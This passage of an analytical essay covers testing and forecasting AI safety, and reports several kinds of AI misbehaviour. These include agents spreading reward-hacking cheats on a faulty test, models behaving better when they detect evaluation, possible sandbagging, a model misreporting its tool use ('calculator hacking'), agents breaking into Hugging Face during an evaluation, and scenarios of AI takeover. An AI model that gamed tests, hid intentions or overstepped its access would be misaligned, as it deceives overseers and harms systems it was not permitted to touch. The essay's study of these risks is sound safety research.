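They suggest that the benchmarks missed two things. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. For one task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants with AI ordered the right materials about as often as those without it. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

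The trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the investigators tracked. At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the investigators estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range makes a very large benefit unlikely for the models and users in the trial.

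The trial was itself a partial test. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, participants did the tasks separately, and the investigators had simplified some of the tasks, so real projects would be harder. But models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and more people have learned to use them well. The trial is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores overstated what beginners could do at the time, but weak evidence about what they can do now.

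### Adding other agents

Other agents can change an agent's behavior even when its model and task stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

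Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any teammate had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had checked a teammate's cheat, and almost always rejected it | 34% |

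The second row is much higher than the first because of one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

A tester who had measured that a single agent cheats 7% of the time, and assumed that agents act independently, would expect all four members of a team to cheat about once in 40,000 cases. But suppose one agent works first and the other three see its accepted code. If each then copies a cheat 94% of the time, all four will cheat in about 6% of cases.

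Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheat on display, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after a second warning.

The accepted cheat may have spread because its acceptance looked like permission to cheat, because it showed agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, or both. Vaid found support for both explanations. The "accepted" label increased copying, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

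The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments show that an agent's record alone can be a poor guide to its conduct in a team. Their figures can't be used to estimate how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Outside these experiments, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated during a test had communicated and acted together.

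### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Artificial tests contain many clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files, or a secret that turns up just when the model has a reason to misuse it. A model's training data also includes a great deal about AI testing.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked AI models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and records of AI activity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one random test and one random real case, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

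AI models sometimes write, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests, according to its system card, a report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

There is evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief itself made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore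 disappear in real use. By mid-2026, such evaluation awareness had become a practical obstacle to safety testing.

An AI model's behavior can change because it is being tested. A test could copy every other condition of use and still not be representative if the model detected one clue that it was in a test. This problem does not arise with a dam, because its concrete bears the same load whether or not engineers are measuring it. Any difference between test and use must come from a physical condition, such as the height of the water or the state of the rock, and engineers can look for that condition and try to reproduce it.

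The closest engineering parallel is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote it on purpose, and investigators exposed it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models can develop the ability to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it, as a result of training.

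More tests of the same kind can lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but only for situations that the model would treat in the same way as those tests. After 10,000 trials without a failure, that bound is about 0.03%. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or build them from records of real use. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, then suppress that activity to see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, misconduct increased in some of the tests.

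### Where AI is easier to test than a reactor

In other respects AI developers are much better placed than reactor engineers. Each reactor has its own welds and valves, but all copies of a model are identical, so a fault that testers find in one copy is present in all of them. Testers can also run the real model at full size, so they have no scale distortion to correct.

AI trials are also cheap, whereas each of the last LOFT reactor experiments cost millions of dollars. If an AI task takes one minute, a developer running 1,000 copies at once could complete 300,000 trials in five hours. If none failed, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below one in 100,000. A reactor fleet would have to operate for centuries to support a comparable claim about accidents.

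Testers can also return a model to exactly the same starting point and change one thing, which nobody could do with the mountain and lake at Vajont. Vaid showed agents two versions of the same accepted cheat, one with an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the line was included.

These advantages are greatest when the software is tested alone. The laboratory trial needed 153 people for eight weeks, no matter how quickly its models could answer questions. Testers can't let an agent make real payments or attack real companies, so they simulate those settings, and an agent may detect from the simulation that it is being tested. The copies stop being identical once each has its own memory and users. Developers replace models so often that much of the evidence is about versions that few people still use.

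Developers can recover some of the certainty of ordinary engineering by limiting what an agent may do. Richard and colleagues suggest giving it a narrow role and adding a separate program that checks each important action against written rules before it takes effect. The program might block any payment above a set amount until a person approves it. Unlike the model, the checking program has a specification, so engineers can test it as they would any other component, but it protects only against actions that its developers thought to forbid.

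## Predicting how AI systems will behave in use

If a developer sends an AI model 10,000 representative queries and sees no failures, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures, and people send language models billions of queries a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion test queries, as many as the model might get in a day or so of use. Developers therefore have to extrapolate from smaller samples, smaller models and earlier releases.

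### Forecasting the worst query

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may comply with it one time in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has five steps:

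1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, of the kind the model will get in use.
2. For each query, measure the probability p that the model gives the unwanted answer. Testers can ask the same question hundreds of times. If they care about one exact wording, they can instead calculate its probability from the numbers the model computes for each successive word.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
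4. Take the ten highest scores, plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries gets the unwanted answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 gets it one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in step 4 means the exponent falls by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

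| Number of queries | Chance of the unwanted answer for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The straight line has some mathematical support. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the pattern that produces a straight line.

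They tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their forecasts of the worst query, some of which started from 100 queries, 72% were that close and the average error was a factor of about 50. Some misses were therefore very large, although most were between tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

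Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one query in a whole deployment gets the unwanted answer. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The method assumes that the queries in use come from the same source as the test queries. That is reasonable for ordinary users over a short period, but people who want dangerous information will reword their queries until one works. Jones and colleagues extended the line by a factor of about a thousand at most. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend it by a factor of a million, and a new kind of query could break the pattern within that range.

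### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Asking a model the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then divide the weight of each harmful answer by how many times more likely the alteration made it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the alteration made each of them 1,000 times more likely. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

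The technique matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues checked it only on small models, against samples of 10,000 answers, which are too few to confirm failure rates much below 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. It pauses the original model partway through its answers and gives more of the sampling budget to the answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

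These methods have shown how uneven the risk is. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times. Wording mattered even more. For a question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the model would give a harmful answer about once in eight million attempts with the original wording, but in 28% of attempts with the worst of 25 innocent rewordings.

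Failures on harmless tasks can cluster too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Changing the names made little difference, but for some of the numbers, failures were concentrated at a few values. A sample that missed those values would make the model look much more reliable than it was.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

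Developers also extrapolate before a large model exists. They train a series of small models and record each one's *training loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The loss usually follows a power law:

L = L₀ + kC^−a

C is the amount of computing used in training, L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and k and a are constants fitted to the small models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing.

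Particular abilities are harder to predict than the loss because they can change much faster. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If larger models raise the success rate per step from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, success on the whole problem goes from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Testers who recorded only complete solutions would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump. Scoring each step would give earlier warning, but only if the testers knew what the steps were. Trends can also reverse. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included one task on which earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well.

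More recent evidence suggests that benchmark scores at least tend to move together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used older models' scores, along with one or more known scores for a new model, to predict the new model's other scores. For eight models released in early 2025, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score and less than 4 with ten. This method saves testing time, but it requires a finished model, so developers can't use it to predict the results of their next training run. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to what people can do with a model, as the laboratory trial with beginners showed.

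### Tests built from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in use. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast was.

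Their forecasts for three model releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Among the kinds where they could compare their method with tests that used deliberately difficult prompts, their method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the results. This was close to a blind prediction, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

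Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But it was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the kinds a developer most needs to know about.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations instead of older ones. Most of the gap remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulated software and the real service. Without that difference, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of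 about 2.5. The difference resembles scale distortion in a reactor experiment, except that OpenAI can correct much of it by making the simulation more faithful.

Real conversations also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

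Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it a copy of the relevant code, records of past responses and read-only access to network services. An AI judge shown one real and one simulated record then picked the wrong one as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time.

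The method is still weak on very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a billion real conversations would contain about a hundred such failures. Old conversations also leave out requests that people will make only when a new model can do more. Because the same AI grader judges both the forecast and the outcome, the two can agree even if the grader misses a kind of misbehaviour in both.

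### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can also test a new model by releasing it in stages, much as engineers fill a reservoir in steps. The developer gives the model to its own staff, then to a small share of users, and widens access only if the results are acceptable. Suppose a service handles a billion queries a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. A failure that happens once in 10 million queries would then occur about once a day, with a 95% chance of at least one occurring within three days, but someone would have to notice it among 30 million answers.

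Staged release works well for failures that are frequent, easy to recognise and possible to undo, such as wrong medical advice. It is much less useful when a single failure causes most of the damage. Withdrawing a model will not recover a company's deleted records or take back weapon-building instructions it has given a user. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't withdraw the model.

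Some harms take longer to appear than any trial period. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to look for effects such as addiction to AI, which might take months to develop. They also warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes. The OpenAI data support this warning, because the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that variation, however.

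An AI system can also do damage before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, by the commentator Pueyo, neither company noticed for days. The break-in happened before the first stage of release, so a staged release could not have caught it. Monitoring could have detected it, but only if the monitoring covered tests and internal use as well as customer use.

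### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A developer may have benchmark scores, forecasts from old conversations, studies of users and records of early use, but no formula combines them. Engineers in other industries bring such evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

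Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

- The main claim is that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming.
- The argument is that such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacks at least one of them.
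- The evidence is mainly the model's results on tests of these two abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing it, but they could not tell exactly what system it covered. "AI model" might mean the model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. They also could not tell which teams "internal deployment" covered, or whether it included the rest of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. These details determine how much harm a scheming model could do and whether the tests resembled its real use, since a model that fails a stealth test without tools might pass it with them.

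The safety case also did not define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper from 2025 had defined it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", but the reviewers thought DeepMind should make clear what scale of harm the safety case covered. They used their own definition, which included any incident that cost more than a billion dollars or killed at least a hundred people. They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither involved concealment. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, but the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage.

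Barrett and colleagues thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks. They thought the results only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance. They also noted that developers are working to improve some of the skills behind stealth and situational awareness, because those skills make a product more useful. A later model could therefore gain both abilities together, but the safety case does not list the observations that would invalidate it.

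The reviewers judged the document by the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, but they didn't know whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or only as research. Research use would be a fair defence for gaps in the evidence, but a weaker one for the missing system definition, since even a research argument needs to specify what it is about.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first critical test

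Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that evidence from today's AI systems will not carry over to the systems that matter most. They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can make mistakes and fix them. In the second, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Developers have to make AI safe during the first period, using methods that must still work in the second.

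At least one condition of use, a real opportunity to take over, cannot be included in earlier tests. A weak AI with hidden goals has good reason to cooperate, because rebellion would fail, but a sufficiently powerful one does not. If an AI takes over the first time it has a real opportunity, nobody will be left to run another test.

In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares this to the loss of the Viking 1 lander. NASA had designed it to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander, so engineers could not send a correction. Yudkowsky accepts that engineers learn a great deal from earlier missions and tests, but thinks this may still not be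 enough for the first attempt at something new.

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by an alignment researcher, gives the most detailed reply and rejects the sharp division into two periods. AI abilities have grown continuously, and companies give each generation of models longer tasks and more independence. If models were developing a tendency to pursue their own goals in secret, the early ones would be bad at hiding it. Developers would see increasingly large failures long before any system could take over, and could learn from each generation how to make the next one safer. The researcher accepts that people might explain these failures away, but argues that they would then have missed many chances, rather than having had only one. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes Yudkowsky's case that it is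 more than 98% likely.

A commenter on the first reply describes how gradual progress could still leave a gap in what researchers can study. If models can hide their intentions reliably at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level, researchers could catch and study the models below the first level. Their remedies would also have to work on the models between the two levels, which would look safe.

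The two sides are closer than they often sound. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, several participants conclude that both expect to learn something from weaker systems and that they disagree about whether it will be enough. That is partly an empirical question. Several observations would favour the gradual view:

- Researchers catch scheming in weak models, and its frequency changes smoothly from one generation to the next.
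- Remedies developed on one generation reduce misbehaviour in later ones by about as much as researchers predicted in advance.
- Failures in real use grow slowly enough for developers to correct them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if a remedy worked on several generations of models and then suddenly failed, if models behaved well mainly when they recognised a test, or if an AI disabled the systems meant to correct it. A long run of good behaviour would not show whether the view is right, because a safe model and one waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would both behave well.

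The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's forecasts suggest that behaviour often carries over from one model to the next, but they covered closely related models and fairly common misbehaviour. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure from which everyone could recover, as the gradual view predicts. But the delay in noticing it is a bad sign for a plan that depends on catching failures early. There is also evidence that some models behave better when they recognise a test.

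### The comparison with nuclear power

Both sides use nuclear power as an example. Yudkowsky points out that Soviet engineers had a written theory of why the Chernobyl reactor should not explode, and that reactors of its type ran for years before one exploded. The alignment researcher objects that the book dwells on accidents and never mentions the reactors that worked.

Neither point settles much. The world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three major accidents, show that people can operate a dangerous technology and improve it after failures. But those improvements depended on engineers and regulators surviving each accident to study it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say no one would survive an AI takeover to do the same. Chernobyl is also a poor example of a danger that earlier evidence could not reveal, since engineers at Ignalina had found the control-rod fault three years before. A commenter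 on Yudkowsky's essay adds that two people had independently calculated how such a reactor could explode, but that the remedy seemed too expensive. If that is right, Chernobyl is a warning for the gradual view too, because intermediate failures help only if someone acts on them.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, mostly about weapons, treaties and international rivalry. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear solution would not work for AI is informative.

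Mild tests of the EBR-II reactor predicted how it would respond to severe ones because engineers could measure the effects that controlled its power and knew that the same effects would operate in both, whereas mild tests of the BORAX-I reactor gave no warning of its explosion. To extrapolate as confidently from a weak AI to a powerful one as the EBR-II team did from mild tests to severe ones, researchers would need to measure what makes a model cooperate and know that it would still do so when the model no longer had to cooperate. They can examine some of a model's internal activity, but they cannot yet reliably identify its goals.
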